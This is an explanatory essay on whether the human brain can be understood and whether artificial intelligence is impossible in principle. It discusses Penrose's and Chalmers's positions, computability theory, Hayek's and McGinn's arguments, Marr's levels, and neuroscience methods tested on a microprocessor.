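# Whether the human brain is too complex to understand, and whether artificial intelligence is impossible in principle

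## The two questions and the terms they need

Philosophers have long asked whether humans can understand their own brains and whether a machine could think as humans do. Neuroscientists, logicians and computer scientists have since taken up these questions. Pessimists about the first question hold that the human brain is too complex for humans ever to understand. Pessimists about the second hold that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is impossible, because no machine could have a person's intelligence, or because no machine could have a mind.

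Roger Penrose, the British mathematical physicist, is the best-known thinker to connect the two questions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, interpreted Penrose's books *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) as arguing that nobody can understand natural minds or construct artificial ones without new physics (*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, 1995). McCarthy did not object to new physics but thought neither task required it. On this reading of Penrose, at least understanding natural minds could become possible with new physics.

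This report uses "intelligence" to mean the capacity to solve problems and reach goals across many situations, and judges it by what a system does. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as the feeling of a scraped knee or the taste of chocolate. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be a conscious system. These definitions leave open whether a system can have one without the other.

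### What "understand the brain" can mean

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) collects answers from twelve researchers. Most doubted that we would ever understand the brain completely, but they meant different things by understanding. Emily Murphy, a professor of law, said it could mean predicting, modelling or manipulating behaviour, depending on the purpose. Arjun Bharioke, who studies neural circuits, wants to be able to look at a group of neurons and guess correctly what they will do; a replica of the brain would not satisfy him. Ehud Ahissar gave more weight to building things, and cited the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand."

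Four of these senses recur: explaining the brain's principles, predicting its activity in detail, simulating it, and repairing it. Success in one does not bring success in the others. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, imagined a working model of a brain circuit that was accurate down to the ion channels in each neuron. If running the model were the only way to find out what the animal would do, they would be reluctant to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises. Their own standard, which also comes from Feynman, is that physicists understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. An engineer, for example, can say a good deal about how water will flow through a pipe without computing the path of every eddy. For the brain, the counterpart would be a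 set of simplified models at different levels of detail that researchers could use to learn which biological details matter for a given behaviour.

Similarly, *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest to predict brain responses to films, states that prediction and explanation do not imply each other, though better predictions help researchers choose between explanations. Repairing the brain may not require a full explanation or a full simulation of it. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that a model that reliably predicts a system can also be used to control it, as in devices that connect brains to computers. Peter Dayan, another researcher the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre asked, hopes for useful predictions and treatments in psychiatry in the medium term, most of them without detailed knowledge of the molecules at a particular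 synapse.

Dayan also put the chance of a complete understanding of the brain, with nothing left unspecified, at essentially zero. But he noted that physicists have no such understanding of fundamental particles either, despite having a theory with enormous predictive power. His estimate therefore doesn't show that the brain in particular is beyond our understanding. The first claim is only interesting if it is about a kind of understanding that scientists have achieved elsewhere, such as an account of the main principles.

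It is also unclear who is supposed to understand the brain. Murphy doubted that any single human brain could take in something so complex, and asked how people might express their shared knowledge so that others could comprehend it. Even if one person can't understand the brain, a scientific community with books and computers might.

### What "AI is impossible" can mean

The second claim has three main versions. The first is that no machine will match human performance. The second is that a machine might match it but would not understand anything. The third is that no machine will be conscious. Tests of what machines can do bear directly on the first version but much less on the other two, because someone who already thinks a machine could perform well without understanding or being conscious will not be persuaded by better performance.

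Penrose holds all three views about computers. In a recorded talk at the University of Oxford, he said that no computation, however complicated, would evoke consciousness or do the things he believes consciousness is for. But in Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, he allowed that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does. His arguments are about computers, not every kind of artefact. If somebody built a physical duplicate of a brain, nearly everyone in the debate would expect it to be conscious.

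Any of these versions can be a claim about what is impossible in principle or about what is out of reach in practice. Something is impossible in principle if logic, mathematics or physical law rules it out, and out of reach in practice if we currently lack the time, money or tools to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023) illustrates the difference with a simple example. To check whether a formula of elementary logic is true whatever the facts are, one can write out every combination of true and false for its variables and test each one. This method always works in principle, but each new variable doubles the number of rows, so 10 variables need 1,024 rows and 300 need about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A problem is *intractable* if a machine with unlimited resources could solve it,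 but the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem for the solution to be usable.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction among objections to conscious digital machines. Some objections raise serious practical obstacles, while others imply strict impossibility. A third, weaker kind counts only against the theory that computational organisation determines consciousness. Someone who rejects that theory can still think that some digital machines could be conscious, given the right hardware. It is also possible to accept the theory but deny that digital machines qualify, by holding that the computation must be analogue. So a good argument against a theory of mind may give no reason to think that AI is impossible.

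### Why neither claim settles the other

The claim that the human brain is too complex to understand is separate from the claim that artificial intelligence is impossible. People who infer the second from the first assume that nobody can build the brain's equal without understanding the brain, just as engineers usually understand a bridge before they build it.

Natural selection produced human brains without a designer who understood them, so building a brain does not require understanding it. Penrose can accept this without giving up his own view. In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) argued that selection could have made use of noncomputational ingredients if nature contains them. Evolution therefore does not show that a brain could be built from computer parts.

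Machine learning supplies a second counterexample, because people built capable systems before they began to explain them. Programmers choose the general structure of an artificial neural network and a rule for adjusting the strengths of its connections, and training on data then sets those strengths. Gao and Ganguli observed in 2015 that researchers know every connection in such a network, the activity of every unit and its whole training history, and can run virtually any experiment on it, yet still lacked a meaningful understanding of how it works. The difficulty remains in much larger systems. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the way general-purpose models acquire capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Researchers have made progress. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of papers from the AI company Anthropic,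 includes toy networks in which researchers can fully work out how one unit comes to respond to several unrelated concepts.

The reverse combination is also coherent, and Penrose's position is close to it. He told Edge that consciousness is beyond the physics we know now, but not beyond physics altogether. If he is right, a future science might explain the brain even though no computer could do what the brain does.

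The two claims are independent except when "understand" means "simulate in full on a computer". A computer that reproduced everything a person would do in any situation would match human performance, so artificial intelligence, defined by performance, would be possible. So if no computer could match human performance, the brain could not be understood in this sense. The claims remain independent when understanding means explanation, which is the sense most neuroscientists seem to care about.

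### Turing machines, halting and the Church-Turing thesis

Arguments about what is impossible in principle require a precise idea of a computer, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary device with an endless paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The current state and the scanned symbol determine the machine's next step, in which it prints or erases a symbol, moves the tape one square, changes its state, or does some combination of these. Turing modelled the device on a human clerk working with pencil and paper, which is what "computer" meant at the time. He also showed that a single *universal* machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine. Nearly every modern computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite.

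A problem is *computable* if some Turing machine gives the right answer in every case. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proposed that the computable problems include every problem a person could solve by rote, that is, by following a finite list of exact instructions that require no insight. This is the *Church-Turing thesis*. Since "by rote" is informal, the thesis is not an ordinary theorem, but the evidence for it is strong. Church, Turing and several others defined computation in very different ways, and all their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

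The logician Kurt Gödel used Turing's analysis to define a *formal system* in general as a mechanical procedure for producing formulas, called its provable theorems. The familiar example is a set of axioms with rules of inference, and a Turing machine can list everything that follows from them. Penrose's argument starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved.

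Some well-defined problems are *noncomputable*. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to find one program that can correctly determine, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. The logician Martin Davis formulated it in the 1950s, though people often credit it to Turing. Single cases can be easy, such as a program that adds two numbers and then stops. A harder case is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, because it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture about primes is false.

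No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program would eventually stop on that input. Suppose somebody has written such a program, called H. Then it is easy to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs "it stops", D goes into an endless loop; if H outputs "it runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs that it runs for ever, and runs for ever if H outputs that it stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Faster hardware would not help, because the proof does not depend on speed.

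It does not follow that people can solve the halting problem, or that brains do anything noncomputable. The Church-Turing thesis does not establish the opposite either, although some philosophers have thought it does. John Searle, for example, took it to follow trivially from the thesis that a computer can simulate a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this inference because Church and Turing were discussing what a clerk can calculate, and a brain is a physical object. The inference needs a further claim about physics, such as that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy, and whether that is true remains open. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start from a computable state and evolve in a way no Turing machine can approximate, but nobody knows whether nature permits such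 starting states. Penrose's proposal requires noncomputable physics of some kind. In a summary of his first book, Penrose (1990) suggested that physical law leaves room for action that no computer can properly simulate, probably in an area where present theory is seriously incomplete.

### Penrose's four positions and Chalmers's three questions

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose sorted the possible views on computation and awareness (his usual word for consciousness) into four:

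- **A.** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computations is enough to produce awareness.
- **B.** The brain's physical action produces awareness. A computer can simulate that action, but the simulation does not by itself produce awareness.
- **C.** The right physical action produces awareness, and no computer can even simulate that action properly.
- **D.** No physical, computational or other scientific account can explain awareness.

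Penrose defends C. Observation could in principle distinguish B from C. If B is true, a computer with no awareness could still behave exactly like a person. If C is true, and awareness affects behaviour as Penrose believes, every computer must fail to match human behaviour in some respect, so what machines achieve is evidence against C but could never be evidence against B.

A reviewer in Plus Magazine suspected that Penrose wanted the list to be exhaustive, so that he could establish his own view by eliminating the rest. The philosopher David Chalmers found a more specific fault. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out that A, B and C are about what produces awareness, whereas D is about what explains it. He replaced the list with three questions. What does it take to *simulate* our physical action? What does it take to *evoke* awareness? And what does it take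 to *explain* awareness? To each one can answer that computation is enough (C), that it takes physical features beyond computation (P), or that not even physics is enough (N). This gives 27 combinations, most of which nobody holds. Chalmers placed himself and four others as follows, with some hesitation about Searle:

| Thinker | Simulate | Evoke | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dennett, philosopher | C | C | C |
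| John Searle, philosopher | C | P | P |
| Roger Penrose | P | P | P |
| David Chalmers | C | C | N |
| John Eccles, neurophysiologist | N | N | N |

Chalmers's row combines two positions from Penrose's list. He thinks that the right computation would produce both human behaviour and consciousness (position A), and that neither computation nor physics alone will explain why consciousness comes with that computation (position D). Because a person can hold both views without contradiction, D is not an alternative to the other three positions, and an argument for C does not refute D. Chalmers is also optimistic about AI while being pessimistic about one part of understanding the brain.

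Penrose accepted that the questions differ but thought the differences mattered more to philosophers than to scientists. He argued that a scientist goes by what can be observed from outside, and would suspect that a system simulating all the outward effects of consciousness was conscious. He also held that a scientific explanation is simply a theory that provides, in principle, a mathematical simulation. On that view, only two of the combinations, CCC and PPP, are really scientific. Going by outward behaviour is a reasonable rule of thumb, but equating explanation with simulation is much harder to accept, because a perfect simulation of a brain might leave its users with no idea how the brain works.

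Penrose also conceded that the arguments in *Shadows of the Mind* concern the first question almost entirely. His argument from Gödel's theorem, if it works, shows that computers cannot do everything people can. Its failure would not affect Searle's position, because Searle never denied that a computer could simulate human behaviour.

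## Whether a brain is too complex for a brain to understand

There are three arguments for the claim that humans can never understand the human brain. The first is that the brain has too many parts, and the second is that nothing can contain a complete model of itself. The third, made by the philosopher Colin McGinn, does not depend on complexity. He argues that human minds may lack the concepts needed to explain how a brain produces consciousness.

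### The number of parts and the length of a description

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that a sample of four only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, by Roberto Lent's group, used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has clearly explained the difference. Lent (2025) still defended the figure of 86 billion in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, and stressed how hard it is to study human brains after death.

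Synapses, the connections between neurons, are harder to count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published estimates of about 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain and 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> for the neocortex alone. These estimates are rough, since the neocortex can't have more synapses than the whole brain. Researchers at Google and Harvard found about 150 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes that volume as roughly a millionth of a brain, so the count also suggests a total of around 10<sup>14</sup>.

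Nobody will ever know the brain as a list of connections, because reading them out at one per second would take a person about three million years. But the number of parts is a poor guide to how hard something is to understand. A litre of water contains more than 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, and physicists understand water fairly well. The African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, about three times the human number, but few people would conclude that it is three times as hard to understand as ours. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of those neurons in the cerebellum.

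A better measure of an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, a definition Andrei Kolmogorov and others introduced in the 1960s. A very short program can print a billion zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a billion coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the results.

A list of the brain's connections would take up about 450 terabytes. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because 2<sup>36.3</sup> is about 86 billion, so naming the target of each of 10<sup>14</sup> connections takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) makes nearly the same calculation and compares the result with the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four and so carries at most two bits, which limits the genome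 to about 750 megabytes. The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has room to specify every neuron and synapse. The human genome must instead supply rules for wiring. A rule can be much shorter than a description of the network it produces. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

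A grid performs no task, so Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether short rules could also encode a skill. They trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connection strengths to read handwritten digits. They then trained a much smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate those strengths from labels on the two units each connection joins. The generated network read 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for the fully trained original and 10% for a random network. With stronger compression, by a factor of 1,038, accuracy before further training was 79%. However, the compressed wiring gave no head start on pictures of clothing, and Shuvaev and colleagues did not intend their method as a realistic model of how brains develop.

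The genome does not completely describe the brain. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, argue that it isn't even a blueprint, because no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular piece of brain the way part of a blueprint corresponds to part of the product. The genome works only in an environment and inside a cell, which has its own inherited structure. It also relies on chemistry and physics that it does not encode, much as a recipe relies on what heat does to dough. Even genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions turn out differently. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) likewise treats the brain's architecture as jointly shaped by genetic constraints, random events during development, and the environment.

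The complexity of a person's brain can exceed the genome's 750 megabytes, because chance and experience add information that the genome does not contain. A description of one adult's brain, memories included, might take many terabytes even at its shortest, though nobody knows how far it could be compressed. But most neuroscientists want to know how brains in general develop, learn and decide, and the comparison with the genome gives some reason to think that compact rules explain much of this.

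Compact rules can still be hard to understand. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture needs only a few lines, but working out whether it ever stops means settling the conjecture, which dates from 1742. So neither the number of synapses nor the small size of the genome shows whether we can understand the brain.

### Pugh's quip and Hayek's proof

According to a popular quip, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the line to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to around 1938. Two publications from 1980 attribute it to the biologist Lyall Watson.

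The quip assumes that a brain's capacity to understand can never catch up with its own complexity. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), tried to prove this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain something, a brain builds a model of it, and building a model is a kind of classification.
2. The complexity of an object is the number of properties by which the classifier sorts it.
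3. A classifier that sorts by *n* yes-or-no properties must be able to respond differently to every combination of them. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so ten properties require 1,024 different responses.
4. A classifier is therefore always more complex than the things it classifies.
5. So no brain can fully explain a brain as complex as itself.

Hayek's conclusion was weaker than the quip. He thought people could have what he called an explanation of the principle, just as someone can know how clockwork works without being able to say where the hands of a particular clock will be. He ruled out only a detailed explanation of what a particular brain does in particular circumstances. He allowed that people who knew the principle might build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted its behaviour. His pessimism about understanding the brain therefore does not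 support pessimism about AI.

Even this weaker conclusion does not follow, because step 4 compares two different quantities. It measures an object by how many properties it has, and a classifier by how many combinations of properties it can tell apart. A sorting machine can respond to many lengths, while each rod it sorts has only one, but we cannot infer from this how long a description of the machine would be. Lewis (2017) reads Hayek's case against reducing psychology to physics as mainly computational, and the theory of computation contains a counterexample to step 4. A universal Turing machine with only a few dozen instructions can imitate a machine with millions.

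One of Hayek's own illustrations also fails. He pointed out, correctly, that a calculating machine whose display goes up to 999,999,999 can perform far more distinct additions than it can show. But if we count every ordered pair of whole numbers whose sum fits on the display, there are 500,000,000,500,000,000 additions, and the machine could show that number in two parts.

Hayek's second argument was that for a mind to explain completely how it pictures the world, its picture would have to include a picture of itself, which would include another, and so on for ever. He called the idea of a mind explaining itself a logical contradiction.

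### A program that contains its own description

Programmers have known for decades how to avoid this regress. Here is a complete program in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name `s`. In that text, `%r` marks a gap for a quoted copy of another text, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` stands for a percent sign. The second line fills the gap in `s` with `s` itself and prints the result. The output matches the program character for character, with `s = ` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, and then `print(s % s)` on a new line.

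The stored text is a template with a gap in it rather than a copy of the whole program, so there is no regress. The program uses the text twice, once as the template and once to fill the gap.

The American logician Stephen Kleene had already proved in 1938 that the trick is completely general. His *recursion theorem* applies to any task T that a computer can perform on the text of a program together with some input. It states that there is a program *e* which, given any input *x*, performs T on *e*'s own text and *x*. The proof is short:

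1. For any program *q*, let *d*(*q*) be the program "take an input *x* and run *q* on the pair (*q*, *x*)". A computer can write *d*(*q*) by pasting the text of *q* into a fixed form.
2. Let *g* be the program "take a pair (*q*, *x*), write out *d*(*q*), and perform T on *d*(*q*) and *x*".
3. Let *e* be *d*(*g*).
4. By line 1, running *e* on *x* means running *g* on the pair (*g*, *x*). By line 2, that means writing out *d*(*g*), which is *e*, and performing T on *e* and *x*.

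If T is "print the text", then *e* prints its own text. If T is "count the characters", *e* outputs its own length. T could even be "simulate the first million steps", in which case *e* simulates the start of its own run. So a system can contain and use a complete description of itself without contradiction.

This removes a supposed logical barrier, but it doesn't show that people can describe their own brains. Nobody is born with access to their own wiring, and a brain may not have enough memory to store hundreds of terabytes about itself. A system can also have a description of itself without understanding it, as the two-line program above does.

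### What a system cannot predict about itself

Self-prediction has limits. By the recursion theorem, there is a program whose instructions are to run itself on input *x* to the end, then print the answer plus one. Each run starts another before it can print anything, so the program never finishes.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that physical predictors face a similar problem, even in a world that follows Newton's deterministic laws. To predict its own future in full, a machine needs an up-to-date description of its state. But recording the description changes that state, and the calculation takes time, so the complete answer comes too late to count as a prediction.

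In 1960, Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, made a related point about people. Suppose a scientist works out what a woman is about to choose and shows her the prediction. If she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the prediction was based on. The scientist might find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. But it might not come true if she disbelieved it, so she would not be wrong to reject it.

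Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that no observer can use measurements to distinguish all the states of a system that contains the observer. The whole system has more states than the observer does, so some different states of the system must look the same from inside.

These limits concern a system that tries to know or predict itself completely, often while it is still running. They apply to laptops as well as brains, and engineers understand laptops. They do not stop a neuroscientist from studying other people's brains and learning principles that also hold for her own. Kurt Gödel, reasoning from his incompleteness theorem, left open a different limit, that the mind might be a machine unable to understand its own functioning.

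### Whether a community can understand what no member does

In his quip, Pugh also treats understanding as something a single brain does alone, whereas scientists divide up the work and use books and computers. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer's staff can collectively explain any part of it.

It seems reasonable to say that the company understands the airliner, because the designers limited how the parts affect one another. An engine specialist can rely on a short specification of the wing and leave its other details to a colleague. If the brain divides up in a similar way, neuroscientists can share the job of understanding it.

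Hayek thought the mind could not be divided up like this. He held that every mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody could fully explain one without explaining them all. If he was right, a thousand specialists might each understand a fragment while none of them could explain why a patient forgot a name. They might still predict the lapse with computers and prevent it with drugs, but they could hardly be said to have explained it, even as a group. Sharing the work helps only to the extent that the brain can be divided into parts that one person can master, and experiments will have to determine how far it can.

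### McGinn's argument from cognitive closure

McGinn's argument would be unaffected even if the optimists were right about everything above. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are real. Human minds also evolved, so we shouldn't expect them to be open to every property.

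McGinn then assumed that consciousness has a natural explanation. Some property of the brain, which he called P, must account for it, and P is no more miraculous than whatever links the liver to bile. He asked whether humans could ever understand P, and saw two possible routes.

The first route is introspection, which reveals people's experiences to them but not how those experiences depend on the brain. People can also introspect only their own kind of experience. McGinn argued that if people understood in general how brains produce experience, they would understand what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, and he thought creatures without such experiences could not understand them.

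The second route is to study the brain. The senses present things as laid out in space, and McGinn could not conceive of any spatial property of the brain that would explain its link with consciousness. Scientists can infer things they can't perceive, as they did with molecules, but he argued that they infer only what they need to explain their observations. Explaining observations of the brain as a physical object requires only more physical properties, so scientists would never need to infer P. McGinn concluded that P is closed to us, and that larger frontal lobes wouldn't help our descendants if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection.

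The philosopher Owen Flanagan named this position the "new mysterianism" (HandWiki, *Cognitive Closure*, 2022). Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Monkeys can't understand even the questions about electrons, let alone the answers, whereas humans understand the question of how brains produce consciousness and have a language in which they can state and follow an unlimited number of new ideas. McGinn had already replied to part of this by arguing that a mind might recognise a problem without being able to solve it, as children often do. But children usually learn the answer as they grow up, so the example does little to show that any human ignorance is permanent.

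Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish between being unable to represent a theory and being unable to find it intuitively satisfying. For example, physicists can write down, test and use quantum mechanics even if nobody can comfortably picture what it describes. A correct theory of consciousness might be like that. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* defends McGinn by arguing that access to a theory requires an inner grasp of it, not just the ability to represent it. This reply protects the thesis but weakens it, because humans could then discover the true theory, confirm it, and still count as closed to it.

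The weakest step in McGinn's argument is the claim about inference, which is also the step the rest depends on most. Researchers who study consciousness don't work only from observations of the brain. They also use people's reports of what they experience, and they look for theories that fit both. McGinn can answer that such work yields correlations and never an intelligible link, but that is close to what he set out to prove. Arias Domínguez (2019) goes further in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, describing the closure thesis as an intuition rather than an argument, and one that fits poorly with intellectual history. McGinn himself supplied an example when he conceded that John Locke now looks wrong to have thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us.

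Nobody has shown that humans can understand P, the property of the brain that McGinn thinks explains consciousness, so he could still be right that we can't. But his thesis is only about consciousness. He thought people were "not entirely out of our depth" in devising theories of language, even though he considered language a more complex product of evolution than consciousness. His argument gives no reason to expect that we can't understand memory, decision-making or language.

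## What it would mean to understand a brain, and how hard the search is

Nothing so far rules out an explanation of memory, decision-making or language. Finding one may still be very hard in practice, and it is easier to judge how hard if we know what a good explanation would contain.

### Marr's three levels

The usual answer comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who developed it with Tomaso Poggio and set it out in *Vision* (1982). Marr held that a full explanation of anything that processes information covers three levels. The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, the *algorithmic* level is the procedure it follows, and the *implementation* level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

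Barn owls can catch mice in total darkness by ear, and researchers can explain part of this ability at all three levels. The problem is to work out how far to the left or right a sound comes from. A sound from the right reaches the right ear up to about a quarter of a millisecond before the left, so the owl can get the direction from the delay.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to measure such delays. Signals from the two ears travel along a row of detectors from opposite ends, and each detector responds most when both signals reach it together. If a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left, the signals coincide at the detector whose path from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the left. The position of the most active detector indicates the sound's direction. Around 1990, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found such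 a circuit in the owl's brainstem, where nerve fibres supply the delays and neurons act as the detectors.

We can know what problem a brain solves without knowing how it solves it. Gerbils also locate sounds using the delay between their ears, but they seem to compare the overall activity of two large groups of neurons instead of using a row of detectors.

### Neuroscience on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience lead to explanations like this one. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers, because engineers already know how it works. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction to add two numbers, for example, switches on a row of one-bit adders. Each adder consists of a few logic gates,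 and each gate of a few transistors.

Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections. Their simulation was accurate enough to run the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour and analysed the chip's activity as the games started up.

Neuroscientists often damage part of a brain to find out what it is for. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", and the pattern would probably not carry over to other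 games.

Jonas and Kording then recorded the transistors' switching as if it were the firing of neurons. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. Neuroscientists use the same kind of evidence to identify what a neuron responds to, yet none of the five transistors picked out as examples directly helped set the brightness.

Other methods produced results much like brain data. Activity was only weakly related between pairs of transistors but strongly coordinated across large groups, as in real neurons. Average activity in patches of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. Sorting transistors by their connections suggested several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

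Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect. But it missed the reverse influence in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These patterns reflect real signals but reveal little about what the chip does with its data.

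Many of these findings were true, but none explained what a part did, as "this part adds numbers" would. The methods described the machinery and its activity but gave no way to infer the procedure it carried out.

Neurons are noisier than a chip's transistors, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs. Jonas and Kording argued that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, predictable and completely open to experiment. Their argument is convincing about size and noise but less so about specialisation. A processor sends every task through the same few circuits, and what they do depends on a program stored elsewhere. Brain regions are probably more specialised, so damage to one should be more informative.

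Jonas and Kording also acknowledged that better experiments were possible. If they had made the chip repeat one addition endlessly, they would have learned much more from disabling transistors. If they had suspected that it contained adders, they could have searched for them. Owl researchers knew what to look for because Jeffress had proposed his row of detectors about forty years before anyone found it in an owl. The study is a good reason to distrust some common inferences in neuroscience, but it gives little reason to think that brains are too complex for us to understand. Jonas and Kording blamed current approaches rather than neuroscientists' ability.

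Sometimes researchers can't answer a question about the brain because the question is flawed. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, Yarkoni (2018) discussed the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people in a scanner can think about whatever they like. Many researchers want to know its core function. Yarkoni suspects it has none, beyond supporting the various things people think about at rest, because the network is what shows up when researchers compare rest with other tasks. If so, their failure to find a core function is no more a sign of the brain's complexity than failing to find a purpose for a Donkey Kong transistor is a sign of a microprocessor's.

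### Understanding how a network learns

Some systems may have no short description at the algorithmic level, however good the experiments are. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this is probably true of artificial networks trained on complex tasks, and may also be true of brains.

Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. Researchers struggled to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

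Lillicrap and Kording think the explanation lies in the world the networks learn about. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No short rule generates such facts, and people know about roughly 30,000 categories of object.

The code that creates a network is much shorter. It specifies the network's general structure, or architecture, a learning rule, and an objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. Students can learn all three in a course and use them to build networks for new tasks. Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. This fits the comparison with the genome, which can hold rules for development and learning but not a list of connections.

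Many neuroscientists hope for something in between, like the theory of gases, which describes a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the positions of its countless molecules. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the comparison, because gas molecules are interchangeable and retain little of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

Their proposal would provide real understanding, but it would leave out much of what people want to know. Someone who knows how a network learned to recognise cats could train another to recognise tumours, but still couldn't say why the first one classified a particular dog as a cat. Similarly, a neurologist with a forgetful patient needs to know why that patient forgets.

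The argument from balloons is also weaker than it looks, because a brain could store a vast number of unrelated facts by a procedure that people can understand. In the same way, a single page can explain how a library's catalogue works, even though nobody could summarise all the library's books in that space. Lillicrap and Kording partly allow for this, since they accept that someone may eventually find a compact language for describing trained networks.

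### What simplification leaves out

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is more pessimistic. In *The Brain Abstracted*, she argues that neuroscientists can study the brain only by simplifying it, both in the laboratory and in their models. They control an animal's surroundings so that its neurons respond consistently, and they build models that omit most of the brain's chemistry and many of its cells. Strictly speaking, she argues, most of what neuroscientists know about the neural basis of thought holds only under laboratory conditions.

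Chirimuuta draws a good example from history. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many scientists thought the whole brain worked through reflexes like the knee jerk. The theory was attractive because it was simple, but critics rightly complained that it greatly underestimated the brain. The comparison with computers replaced it in the mid-twentieth century. Chirimuuta considers that comparison a useful analogy that people wrongly take literally.

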